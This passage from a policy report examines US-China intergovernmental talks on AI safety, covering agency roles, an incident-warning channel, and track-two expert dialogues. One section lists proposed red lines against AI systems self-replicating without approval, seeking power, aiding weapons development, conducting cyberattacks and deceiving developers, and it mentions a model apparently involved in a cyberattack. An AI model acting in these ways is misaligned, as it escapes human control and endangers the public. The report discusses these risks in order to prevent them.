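The American and Chinese governments each divide responsibility for AI among several agencies. In the earlier talks that Geopolitechs describes, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies supported its delegation. The Treasury secretary is now the lead American official, the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Kratsios speaks for the White House on technology policy.

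These officials do not always agree. Bessent had voiced differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Kratsios supports the dialogue but warned in September, in a remark Stan quotes, that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." An American negotiator who offered China a common testing standard might therefore meet resistance at home before China replied.

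The foreign ministry's answer on 8 October suggests that it does not run the Chinese side of the dialogue alone. Having Treasury lead on the American side helps because Bessent already meets He regularly on trade. But neither man's department tests AI models. Unless technical agencies staff the channel, a warning about a model's behaviour could reach an economist who cannot interpret it without help.

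### Why both governments favour limited talks

Limited talks appeal to the American government because they reduce a danger without slowing its companies. Trump has resisted calls for slower development, arguing that it would help China catch up. Bessent argues that the two countries can compete and still agree on how to handle misunderstandings and military accidents, and that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A channel for warnings fits this policy well because it doesn't require either country to build less powerful AI systems.

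The Chinese government has argued that the two leading AI powers share a responsibility to develop and govern the technology for everyone's benefit, and it presents the dialogue as part of a stable relationship based on equality. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson supported both a central role for the UN and continued talks with Washington. Talks between equals also have diplomatic value for China, which objects to American-led groups that exclude it. When a reporter asked on 16 November whether a new American pact on AI supply chains would affect the Shenzhen meeting, the foreign ministry criticised closed groups but confirmed that the two sides were still in touch about the meeting (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

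EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, who said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust between the governments could hinder progress. His suggestion resembles the case for starting with written protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues rated the least risky area for rivals to work on together.

### Whether talks help a rival

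Critics of the dialogue can make three main complaints. Discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities may reveal how close a country's models are to having them, and which dangers its testers would miss. China could also use the talks to press for weaker chip controls by suggesting that cooperation depends on loosening them. And after a series of reassuring meetings, American politicians might believe a problem is under control when China has changed nothing.

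The record so far gives little support to the complaint about chip controls. The Commerce Department tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still attended. A Chinese critic could instead conclude that the United States takes what it wants from the talks while continuing to hold China back.

The risk of revealing secrets depends on what the two sides exchange. A warning that contains a time, a network address and an assurance that the program has stopped would not help anyone build a better model. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects carries the same risks as the joint evaluations described earlier. The governments could begin by sharing how they organise tests and report failures, without sharing the test questions.

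The risk of false reassurance is harder to dismiss. Since September both governments have been able to tell their citizens that they have an AI safety channel, though nobody has shown publicly that a message can pass through it. They could easily test it with a joint exercise in which each side sends an invented warning without notice and publishes how long the other took to answer. An answer that took three days would show that the channel was not ready.

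A channel also needs to survive changes in the leaders' relationship. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet four times in 2026, which Bessent called unprecedented for a single year. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements on regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Regular contact would be an improvement on the Geneva talks, where officials met only once.

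### What unofficial experts contribute

Track-two dialogues are talks between experts who do not represent their governments. They continued while official contact lapsed, partly because participants can explore ideas without committing their governments to them.

The scientists who had met at Ditchley Park held their next International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, two months before US and Chinese officials met in Geneva. They proposed five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving their developers. They met again in Venice that September. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments for red lines that inspectors could verify.

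These proposals are more precise than anything in the official texts, but they would not settle which incidents to report. The cyberattack red line covers attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm, and the model in the Australian case apparently caused no such harm. An incident channel needs a lower threshold than red lines, which describe what must never happen, because it also has to cover smaller accidents that a frightened government might misread.

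Unofficial experts are well placed to work on that threshold. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, who already share a glossary, could take 20 invented incidents, decide separately which ones each country should report, and compare their lists. Their disagreements would show officials where the definition is unclear. Retired officials and engineers could also rehearse a crisis to see which instructions confuse them.

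It is hard to show that track-two work has changed what governments do. The leaders' promises about human control resemble ideas that experts had discussed for years, but Britain, France and the United States had also publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. The idea could therefore have reached the Lima meeting through official channels. The dialogues' clearest contribution is that some American and Chinese specialists now know one another and can argue about the same definitions.

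### Whether the talks cover shared problems

The September agreement's only reference to using AI well is the word "benefits", and neither government has linked a project to it. Trump's call in Shenzhen for cooperation on "super intelligence" was equally general. None of the published results provides for joint work on disease, extreme weather or cyber defence.

The United States and China first signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024. But the United States narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Scientists can therefore exchange some kinds of data under the agreement, but it does not support joint development of an AI system that would use that data.

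An incident channel could protect work on shared problems even if the dialogue never discussed medical or environmental uses of AI. If the two governments mistook an accident for an attack, they might cut off scientific contact as well as trade. A prompt warning through the channel could prevent that mistake.

The two governments are cooperating on synthetic drugs, another cross-border problem, without any agreement on AI safety. In the same list that announced the AI dialogue, China reported that American and Chinese police had jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries.
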